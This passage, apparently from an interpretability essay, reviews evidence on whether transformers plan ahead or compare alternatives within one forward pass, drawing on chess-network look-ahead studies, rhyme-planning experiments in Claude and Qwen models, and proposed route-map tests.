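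Shared information also doesn't show that the model uses what it encodes about the unused path. The experiment included no interventions on that path, so later layers might not use its code. The code might also be a by-product of finding the chosen path. On short maps, the pass over the prompt shared more information with the model's later state for the second intermediate place than with its later state for the first. The researchers compare this to working backwards from the goal. A model that works backwards will reach places on both correct paths, and it could encode them all as "connected to the goal" without representing either path as something it might do.

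A more basic difficulty arises with the four-road map, where the unchosen road leads to a dead end, so A–C–E corresponds to the decoy. A model that traced the decoy to its end and rejected it for that reason would share more information with the decoy, so its ratio would fall when it should rise. The experiment is evidence that the pass distinguishes unused good paths from bad ones, but it doesn't show whether the pass represents the bad ones as bad.

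### Future moves in a chess network

Chess offers better evidence on consequences, because researchers can work out where a move leads and then alter the network's record of it. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through lines of play. The network can also choose moves without the search, by giving every legal move a probability in one forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, which plays at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without search. This version is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares the way a language model treats a position in text, so researchers can examine the information it holds about a particular square.

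In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. When Leela chooses the knight move, the rook is not yet on h4. If Leela looks ahead, the activations at h4 should still affect its choice. The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. For each, they made a slightly altered board that changed Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker version, to avoid changes that a simple rule of thumb would pick up. They then copied activations from the altered board into the run on the original, one square at a time.

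They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of a move's probability to that of all other moves. In layer 10, changing the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Changing the most influential other square in each puzzle, not counting the first move's own square and the altered one, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

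Two further interventions show how this information moves between squares. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting the single attention weight that links these squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. The researchers blocked these heads from carrying information out of the third move's square, but only for the type of piece that would land there. In the example, this should stop the network from representing what a rook on h4 would attack. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little.

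The last experiment comes closest to testing whether the network represents consequences, because it concerns the effects of a piece on a square where it does not yet stand. A probe also identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. But all of these results concern the line that Leela went on to play, including the rook's future position on h4. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines.

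### Lines the chess network does not play

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked further ahead and at more than one line. Cruz found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, counting both sides' moves, with the seventh near the limit of what the network could use. To study alternatives, Cruz searched about four million puzzles and found only 609 positions where the network gave each of two first moves at least 30% probability and was confident about what would follow either one.

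If the network represents both lines, damaging its record of how line B continues should make it less likely to start line B. Cruz copied activations from an altered board into the square of B's third move, and this often raised the odds of A's first move. Doing the same at the square of A's third move often favoured B. The attention head that carries information back from the third move appeared to work separately in each line. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one good line and varied between types of position, and the smallest group had only 36 puzzles.

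In these positions, the odds of a move depend on information at the square where its line would continue two moves later. This holds for both lines, although the network can play only one, so it comes closer than either of the language model results to showing that the pass represents an alternative it does not choose. However, Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. A network might have learned that certain arrangements of pieces favour a move, and h4 might matter because it belongs to the arrangement, without the network representing a rook arriving there. Blocking the piece-movement heads would be a good way to test this for unchosen lines, but Jenner and colleagues used that method on the chosen line.

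Positions where the network is evenly split are also a convenient case. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied positions where Leela settles on the wrong move. For each layer, they switched off the updates from all later layers and recorded the move the network would then make. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. They called these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficulty.

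In the forgotten puzzles, the network does not choose the winning line but still processes it much like a line it will play. Removing the single attention weight from the third move's square lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the winning move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe identified the third move of the unplayed line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on untrained networks also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the positions themselves. When the researchers reduced the network's weight on avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, so it had not lost the winning line by the time it favored another move.

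In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a newer Leela network's computation down into features, simpler components that often respond to something recognisable, such as an enemy knight. For the network's top two moves in each position, they found the 100 features with the most influence on each move's probability. On average, only 7.05% of the features in the combined set influenced both moves, compared with 0.17% for randomly chosen sets. Leela apparently processes different moves through largely separate features. That alone isn't evidence that it represents the moves' consequences, since the winner-takes-all network also has a separate unit for each reaction.

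Their interventions on one position are more informative. White could give checkmate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and ranked it below a pawn capture at 35.8%. The checkmate works because a white bishop protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook does not guard that square. When the researchers cut the attention links that carry the bishop's control to h7, the move's probability fell only to 23.4%. Subtracting the relevant features at double strength lowered it to 0.7%, but doubling the subtraction does more than remove information and may put the network in a state it never normally reaches. In a cleaner test, they copied the feature for "guarded by the enemy rook" onto h7, which lowered the probability to 9.3%. The probability the network gives an unchosen move thus depends on whether the opponent could answer it. However,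 whether a rook guards a square is a fact about the present board, and the network could lower the move's probability on that basis without representing the capture that would follow.

Leela differs from a language model in ways that probably help it look ahead. Its squares can all exchange information in both directions, and it is trained to reproduce the results of a search program that examines lines of play. Jenner and colleagues therefore draw no immediate conclusions about language models. But the chess experiments show that a transformer can use, within a single pass, information about the continuation of a move it doesn't choose.

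### Testing the road through C

For a comparable test on the route problem, we need a third branch, and all the branches must be longer. Let the roads form the routes A–B–H–D, A–C–J–E and A–F–K–G, with D as the goal. In an otherwise identical map, J leads to G and K leads to E. Both maps have the same answer, B, and the same places, so a probe can't determine from these alone whether C's branch ends at E or G. The branches need the extra step so that no single road in the prompt joins C to E. If the model's state links the two, something must have combined the roads C–J and J–E.

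The model should join the roads, not the probe. A probe with access to every position could find "C to J" at one position and "J to E" at another, and join them itself. It is safer to read one position at a time, after the end of the list of roads, with a probe too simple to do the joining. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) hypothesizes that a transformer trained on path-finding keeps, for each place, a set of the places reachable from it, and that attention merges these sets layer by layer. A probe might then find that the set for C grows from {C, J} to {C, J, E}. The model could also search backwards, storing for each place the places that lead to it. E's set would then contain C, and a probe that read only the state for C would miss the link.

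A pass may also represent only part of an alternative. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer that checks whether each possible next place can reach the goal within a set number of steps. Such a network could record that C fails without recording that C's branch ends at E. A second matching map, with J leading to D and H to E, would reveal this. If the record for C stays the same when its branch moves from one dead end to another, but changes when the branch leads to the goal, the pass represents whether C succeeds but not where it leads. That is a minimal case of the mark, provided that the network actively registers the failure. If C merely lacks a tag that B has, the pass may never have followed C's branch.

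Finally, the record has to affect the answer. An experimenter could take the record for C from the map where its branch reaches D and copy it into the original run, leaving the record for B alone. C's score should rise. The experimenter should measure the score before the softmax, because C's probability would also rise if the change only lowered B's score. Copying in the record from the map where C's branch ends at G should make little difference, since C's branch is a dead end in both that map and the original. Sion ran no interventions of this kind, so it is unknown whether Gemma-4-31B would pass the test.

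## Testing whether a planned later word shapes the words before it

In the chess network, information about a later move changed the odds of the move that had to come first. Representing a future step contributes to deliberation only if it affects the present step in this way. If a traveller pictures herself stepping off a train while she packs, but the picture doesn't affect what she packs or which ticket she buys, she is only daydreaming. A language model's present step is its next word, so the test is whether a planned later word affects the words the model writes before it.

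### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) test for two conditions and speak of latent planning only when a model meets both. Forward planning occurs when a model's internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later. Backward planning occurs when the same representation also causes the model to produce a context that "licenses" the word, meaning earlier words that the later word fits.

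A probe alone cannot show that even the first condition is met. If a model always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, but the task needs no plan. The second condition is harder to meet. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" is easy to predict without knowing the capital.

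Forward planning alone could be a delayed reaction, in which the model stores a word and outputs it later. In backward planning, the later word has some influence on the words chosen before it. But neither condition requires a second candidate word, so a model could meet both without deliberating, like a model that solves the route problem by working backwards from the goal.

### The rabbit couplet

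The best-known evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected to find that the model wrote word by word and chose a rhyming word only at the end.

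To see inside the model, they used a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate a model's feed-forward blocks in a more readable form. In the simplest version, it takes the vector h that enters a block and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

where the matrices W and the vectors b are learned and f is a simple nonlinear function. Training pushes most of the numbers in z to zero. Each number that remains is the strength of one feature, which ideally responds to a single concept, such as rabbits. Researchers can then set a feature to zero, strengthen it or add one from another text, and let the model continue.

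Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, the token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They tried the same change at other positions in the prompt, but it affected the ending only at the newline.

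The words leading up to the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features strengthened features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. Suppressing the "rabbit" features replaced the comparison with phrasing that suited "habit". This is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, and it affected words several positions before the rhyme.

In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

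In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic later repeated the experiment with a different tool on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the newline mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions. They added the difference between the two activations to the model's state at the newline token only.

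With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line compared the man's hunger to "a ferocious mouse". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were clumsy, such as one that mentioned "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers concluded that their edit doesn't produce a fully coherent alternative plan, and suggested that the plan may have more effect at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

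### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Rhymes are complicated, so Hanna and Ameisen began with a case in which the planned word affects only the word just before it. They studied Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba, in five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt ended "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an accountant", but it has to write "an" first, and the only reason to choose "an" over "a" is that "accountant" comes next.

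In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting were active at "is". They strengthened features that promote "accountant", which in turn activated features that promote "an". The model wrote "an", then "accountant" in a later pass.

All five models chose "a" correctly in more than 80% of the prompts that needed it, but "a" is much more common than "an" in English, so a model can do well on those prompts by defaulting to it. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always used the more common form. Recall of "an", the share of prompts needing "an" in which the model wrote it, rose with size and passed 0.8 only at 14 billion parameters. The smaller models sometimes identified the later word but failed to match the earlier word to it. In a similar task with "is" and "are", they could work out that one dog remained and still write "there are 1 dog".

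Hanna and Ameisen then set the planning features to zero on prompts that a model had got right. This made the model worse at choosing "an" but had almost no effect on "a". On prompts that a model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, which greatly improved the choice of "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not produce a similar improvement. When the middle-sized models got "an" wrong, far fewer planning features were active than when they got it right. These models therefore have much of the mechanism but don't activate it reliably.

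The planning features influence the choice between "a" and "an" mostly through the features that promote those words. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others, the effect was much weaker, and boosting the planning features did harm as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore can't come from "accountant" and "an" having similar vectors, which would let strengthening one directly raise the score of the other. Hanna and Ameisen also report that similar features affect the choice between "is" and "are" in phrases such as "there is 1 dog left". They cite this against the possibility that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word and so has nothing to plan, because the model is much less likely to store phrases like "there is 1 dog left" whole.

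These results show that a single forward pass can use a planned word to choose the word immediately before it, which is backward planning over the shortest possible distance. They don't show that the model weighed "accountant" against another profession.

### Rhyming with little backward planning

To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write couplets on 43 topics and kept 985 first lines. The larger models among the five found an exact rhyme more than half the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so about 60% of the time. They seemed to find rhymes differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

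For the line "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that respond near the end of a line of poetry became active. They made the model attend back to the end of the first line and pick up features for the "-ayed" sound, which eventually led it to "laid". A model that works like this already represents the required sound when it starts the line, but has not yet selected a word.

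Hanna and Ameisen tested both conditions by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and added features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then rhymed with the new sound up to about 40% of the time, which showed forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed.

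To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while steering it towards the new sound. If the steered line had been written to lead up to that sound, the model should have produced the new rhyme more often after it. The model rhymed about equally often after both lines, so the intervention had changed the earlier words without making them lead better to the new rhyme.

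The larger models showed signs of shorter plans. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", became active shortly before the word was due and seemed to lead the model toward a phrase such as "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word. Larger models did so more often, but few outputs both contained the word and made sense, with the preceding text adapted to fit.

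### Why a study of 23 models found both kinds

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and reported both forward and backward planning in all of them. For ten families of rhyming words, they generated first lines and recorded each model's activations at the end of the line. They then computed a steering vector, a direction that should turn one rhyme into another:

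s = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

They added this vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and let the model write the second line. For example, without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the correct rhyme without steering.

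Differences in definition explain little of Maar and colleagues' disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen. Maar and colleagues' basic definition of backward planning requires only that the model use its plan when it generates the words leading up to the goal. They count the planning as successful only if those words also make the goal more likely, which is close to Hanna and Ameisen's requirement of a context that licenses the word. Both groups also tested Qwen-3 models on couplets, so neither the task nor the choice of models can fully explain the disagreement.

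The tests of backward planning differ more. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left, for example "And stood for years, enduring every". With the first line gone, any preference for "trick" must come from these words. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and continued to steer. Their models could therefore produce the new rhyme from the steered features whatever words came before it, which could hide a modest contribution from those words.

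Their steering methods differ too. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the rhyme features that their search rules identified, and those rules missed some, so part of the old rhyme probably survived. Maar and colleagues' difference between averages captures more of the rhyme, but it may change the subject as well as the sound. Lines that end in "-ight" often mention light or night, so a vector made from them could steer a poem towards those images. The images could then make "light" a likely ending even with the first line removed, and the completion test can't distinguish this from writing towards a sound.

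The two groups also use different standards of success. In a question-answering task, Maar and colleagues steered 23 models from a noun such as "eye" to one such as "heart". All of them then wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. A shift in frequency is a weaker standard than Hanna and Ameisen's recall of 0.8, and a model can meet it while often choosing the wrong article.

These differences suggest that many models make small adjustments towards a rhyme, mostly in the last few words of a line. The individual cases that Maar and colleagues examined fit this. In one, the first line ended in "pain", and steering changed the end of the second line from "in vain" to "quite sick". This is backward planning over one or two words, much as in the "an accountant" task. Claude's rabbit couplet is still better evidence that a planned word can shape most of a line.

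### Where the rhyme has its effect

Another problem with steering at the last word of the first line is that it may have much the same effect as replacing that word in the prompt, because the model can attend to that position whenever it uses its sound. If an experimenter replaced "brick" with "rain" in the prompt, the model would try to rhyme with "rain" instead, but nobody would call the word "brick" the model's plan. The newline is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have put any rhyme information there.

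Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyme the model would write, on average eight tokens after the newline. A probe at the newline did clearly better than one at the following token in every Gemma model and in the largest Qwen and Llama models. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

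They then used activation patching to see whether the models relied on this information. They chose pairs of words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the model on a first line ending in one, copied in activations from a line ending in the other, and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme. The pairs keep the subject nearly the same, so the results are less open to the worry about images of light. When they replaced the activations in all layers at one position, they got these results:

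| Model | New rhyme after a change at the last word | New rhyme after a change at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the newline. In this model, changing a single layer at the last word had a strong effect in early layers but lost most of it around layer 30, while the effect of changing the newline rose. By then, the model had copied the information from the last word to the newline. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. In the other models, a probe could read the rhyme at the newline, but the models still used the last word.

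The experiment used only five pairs of first lines for each model, with 20 samples each, so the percentages are rough. It also counted only the final rhymes, so it tested forward planning. An experimenter could combine the two methods by using one of these word pairs to change the newline, removing the first line and the final word, and checking whether the remaining words lead to the new rhyme. This would test backward planning without changing the subject.

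In smaller models, a change at the newline seems either to affect the next word or to have no effect. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, injected features for rhyme words into four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When the injection was at the newline, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same. Claude, by contrast, had mostly put "green" at the end of the line. Jacopin also copied the newline's entire state, at every layer, from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention.

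An earlier paper by the same author shows how easily this kind of test can mislead. In the first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin reported reproducing Claude's planning site in two small models. One prompt ended just before its final rhyme word, and injecting the feature for "around" at the last token raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.457. Injecting it at any other position had no effect. Jacopin corrected the claim in July 2026 because the effective position was right next to the output, whereas Claude's was at the start of the line. With no words left to write before the rhyme, the injection may only have pushed the model to produce "around" immediately. Later controls showed that even randomly chosen features usually had their largest effects at the last token, though those effects were far weaker.

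Nainani and Watts (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also found that Gemma 2 2B improvised on the poem task for which Claude had planned. On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next. Whether a model plans may therefore differ between forward passes, so it would be a mistake to label a whole model a planner.

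### How a plan reaches later words

A rhyme that the model represents at the newline reaches later words in the line through cached states. Maar and colleagues found part of this path in Gemma 2 9B. They steered the model at the newline in layer 27 and looked for attention heads that picked up the change at later words. Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, stood out. They then ran the model without steering, replacing only these heads' outputs with those from the steered run. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering's effect on the choice between the old and new continuations. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but the information they retrieved usually had a significant effect only towards the end of the second line.

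We are judging a unit that includes cached positions, so the pass that chooses "like" in Claude's couplet contains both the representation of "rabbit" and its effect. But later passes can't edit the cache, so if the model drops "rabbit" halfway through the line, it has to represent the change at a later position or stop attending to the old position.

### How far ahead models look

Couplets are an unusually favourable case for this test, since a poet knows roughly where the rhyme must fall. In other settings, how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that the computation before the first output token was tied mainly to the next few tokens when a model generated text from a formal grammar, but extended further ahead when the model had to find a path.

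When models reason in writing, they seem to plan only a short way ahead. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states as it reasoned. One of their 12 tasks was to decide whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times. In a model trained specially for such tasks, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 just before the model counted the last digit, no better than guessing, and 0.97 just after. On questions about common knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer near the start of the reasoning. But these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply immediately, so they probably reflected a rough impression rather than a worked-out plan.

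The same researchers found that a probe could sometimes predict how long the reasoning would be, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model had planned every step. In the counting task, a longer list of digits needs longer reasoning, and the list is in the model's input. The prediction was unreliable when the length depended on the path between two points on a map, which was hard for the model to estimate in advance. Because the experiments used only probes, they can't rule out plans in a form that the probes missed, but they are evidence against the idea that a model usually has its full chain of reasoning ready before it writes the first step.

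In stories, a model can appear to look much further ahead. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and classified the main events by whether they changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes could predict the types of at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each type was. Beyond the next event, however, a predictor that saw only the text so far did about as well. Someone reading a story about two estranged sisters can likewise expect their relationship to change at some point without knowing the author's plans.

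They also steered one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, along the direction that predicted changes in relationships. At a moderately high strength, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points, and it fell by 24 when they reversed the direction. The same method failed in Gemma 4 31B, although the probes predicted its next event well. Even in OLMo, they steered at every token, so the result doesn't show that the event was already determined before the model began to write it.

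### Learned associations and plans

A sceptic could argue that a model's apparent plans are only learned associations. On this view, "carrot" and "grab it" activate "rabbit", which activates phrases that often come before it, such as "like a". The model then writes "like" because one association has triggered another, without treating "rabbit" as a goal.

In its weaker form, this reading treats the representation of the later word as a by-product, one of the "breadcrumbs" that Wu and colleagues described. That explains many probe results, including those from ordinary text in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. But it can't explain why the preceding words changed to match when researchers changed the features for "rabbit" or "accountant", since this shows that those features helped determine the preceding words.

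Interventions don't refute the stronger form, in which the features matter but only through learned associations. Some evidence supports it. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and for couplets, and suggest that models learn to plan separately for each common task rather than learning one general ability. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carried rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contributed little when the model answered questions.

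Some of Claude's steered poems also use stock phrasing to reach the injected word. After a first line about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green", and injecting "rabbit" produced "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". A writer can add almost any adjective with "and" and almost any noun with "like a". Other lines fit their endings better. After a line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green" in place of a line about a peaceful night. The associations must at least be flexible enough to combine an injected word with a new subject.

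If a representation of "rabbit" helps select "like" because "like" leads naturally to "rabbit", it guides the current step, even if the connection is a learned association. But this could still be a reactive chain, since one active feature can trigger another without the model comparing "rabbit" with alternatives such as "habit".

An experiment with invented articles could show how far a planned noun's influence on the article before it extends beyond familiar pairings. The prompt would tell the model to put "zu" before the names of animals and "ka" before the names of tools, and then pose a riddle whose answer is "hammer", without using that word. The model can't have learned from English text to connect "hammer" with "ka". An experimenter could replace the features for "hammer" with those for "rabbit" just before the article and see whether "ka" changes to "zu". If it does, the model has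 applied the prompt's rule to a noun it has not yet written. If the noun changes and the article doesn't, the model's success with "an accountant" probably depends on what it learned about English articles in training.

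## Testing whether alternatives are compared or merely compete

Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Claude before it wrote the line that ended in "rabbit". The model may have represented the line that each word would lead to and preferred one of them. Or the word "carrot" may have activated "rabbit" more strongly. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to "habit", but this doesn't settle the question because both explanations predict that switch.

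The second mark of deliberation is comparison, which means that the mechanism selects an option because of an evaluation of what each option leads to. In a mere competition, an option's strength comes from whatever triggered it, as in Sloman's proto-deliberative networks. The difference lies in what the scores depend on:

competition: score(option) = f(situation, option)

comparison: score(option) = V(represented outcome of the option, goal)

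V stands for the evaluation, which the mechanism has to apply to at least two options. A traveller who boards the train because its poster caught her eye has not compared the train with the coach, even if she also noticed a smaller poster for the coach.

### What the softmax contributes

Suppose a pass ends with a score of 2.0 for B and 1.5 for C, and ignore all other tokens. The softmax gives:

P(B) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48) ≈ 0.62

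P(C) = e^1.5 / (e^2.0 + e^1.5) = 4.48 / (7.39 + 4.48) ≈ 0.38

Only the gap of 0.5 matters, so scores of 12.0 and 11.5 would give the same probabilities. The formula has no term for where B or C leads. B may have the higher score because it followed A more often in training, because the prompt mentioned it more recently, or because the network computed that B leads to the goal. The probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38 in all three cases, which is why a softmax alone is at most proto-deliberative.

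A softmax isn't evidence against deliberation either. Any mechanism that evaluates its options still has to pick the highest-scoring one, and a softmax can do that. We therefore have to find out how the scores were computed.

### Changing the goal

Psychologists who study animals have a standard experiment for a similar problem. *Investigating habits*, a review of that research, describes an early version in which animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then gave them the reward together with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until they developed an aversion to the reward. The animals then went back to the lever, which now produced nothing, so they could not learn during the test that pressing it had bad results. If an animal had been pressing because it expected that particular reward, it should now press less. If the lever simply triggered pressing, the aversion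 should make no difference. Animals with a moderate amount of training did press less. After much longer training, animals often keep pressing despite the aversion, according to *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025).

The equivalent test for the route problem keeps the four roads the same and moves the goal from D to E, which should change the answer from B to C. A model that favours B because it is a common name, or because the prompt lists it first, will get the second version wrong. The experimenter needs many maps, because a model that guesses between B and C will get both versions right a quarter of the time.

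Passing this test shows much less about a transformer than about an animal. The animal learned about the nausea away from the lever, so it had to connect the two itself. The transformer's prompt gives the new goal next to the start, so the test rules out only mechanisms that ignore the goal. A transformer could pass with a stored entry such as "at A, heading for E, go to C", which is still a reaction, but to a different input. It could also pass by copying the place next to the goal or by working backwards.

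Animal researchers also change what an action leads to. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines goal-directed behaviour by two effects, the response to a devalued reward and the response to "contingency degradation", in which the experimenter gives the reward whether or not the animal acts. On the map, one could keep D as the goal but make B lead to E and C lead to D. The answer should again change to C. A model that memorised the old map will fail this test, but a model that copies or works backwards will pass again.

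A failed test can also mislead. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if an experiment doesn't reduce the value of the outcome enough, goal-directed actions will look like habits. Similarly, a model might still answer B after the goal has moved because it didn't register the new goal, perhaps in a long prompt that still gives D as the destination in another passage. Before concluding that the model ignores goals, the experimenter should check that it can name the current one.

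### Changing the represented outcome

The next step is to leave the prompt unchanged and alter what the network represents about where each road leads. We can use the longer map from the test for unchosen alternatives, with routes A–B–H–D, A–C–J–E and A–F–K–G and D as the goal. In a second map, H leads to E and J leads to D. If an experimenter takes the network's representations of where B and C lead during a run on the second map and copies them into a run on the first, a network that compares outcomes should switch from B to C.

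There is a trap here. If D is the goal in both maps, the model's answer to the second map is C, and the copied activations may contain that decision instead of a fact about the roads. The experimenter can avoid this by making E the goal of the second map:

| Run | Goal | B leads to | C leads to | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | D | D | E | B |
| Second map | E | E | D | B |
| First map with records from the second | D | E | D | C |

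The right answer to both original problems is B. If the combination produces C, that answer can't have come from either run, so the network must have checked the copied destinations against its own goal. If the answer stays B, the result is harder to interpret. The network may record only whether each road works, such as "C fails", which is the same in both runs, so copying it would change nothing. Or its later layers may read the roads from the prompt again instead of using the altered records.

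Even an answer of C would not quite show that the network compares the roads. It could check B, accept it if it reaches the goal, and check C only if B fails. When every road either succeeds or fails, this procedure gives the same answers as a comparison. Adding tolls would distinguish the two procedures. Suppose B and C both lead to D, with total tolls of 3 and 5, and the network has to find the cheapest route. The experimenter lowers the network's record of C's toll from 5 to 1 and leaves B's alone. A network that compares tolls should switch to C, while one that accepts the first road costing less than 4 will stay with B. If the experimenter instead adds 10 to both recorded tolls, the network that compares them should still choose B, but the other will have no acceptable road.

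Lin and colleagues ran part of this test when they copied the enemy rook feature in their chess network, but they changed only one fact about one move in one position. A full test would change each option's outcome separately and check whether the choice follows the better option.

### A circuit that works back from the goal

A trained transformer can pass the goal-change test without comparing anything, and Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, give a clear example. They trained transformers on maps with several paths running out from a start, only one of which reaches the goal. Their smallest map has exactly the shape of the four-road map. With letters in place of their numbers, one of their prompts reads:

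A C B D C E A B D A

The first eight tokens are the four roads, two tokens per road (A to C, B to D, C to E, A to B). The last two are the goal, D, and the start, A. The model has to produce B next.

The researchers analysed a simplified transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. It finds the answer in two steps:

1. In the first layer, each position copies the token just before it. The final position, which holds A, receives D. The position of D in the list of roads receives B.
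2. In the second layer, the final position looks for a match to the D it has just received. A learned penalty stops it from choosing the D beside it in the question, so it finds the one in the list of roads. It reads what the first layer stored there, which is B.

The copying in the first layer works because one attention score is much higher than the rest. If the score for the previous token is γ and all the others are 0, the final position gives the previous token a weight of e^γ / (e^γ + 9). This weight is about 0.94 when γ is 5 and above 0.999 when γ is 10. Training keeps increasing γ.

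Huang and colleagues call this reverse reasoning. On a map this small, it is the same as the copying shortcut. If E replaces D in the question, the circuit finds E and returns C, so it passes the goal-change test. But it doesn't compare the options. When the goal is D, it doesn't use C or E, and if both roads led to D, it would find two matches and give B and C equal probability, whatever the tolls.

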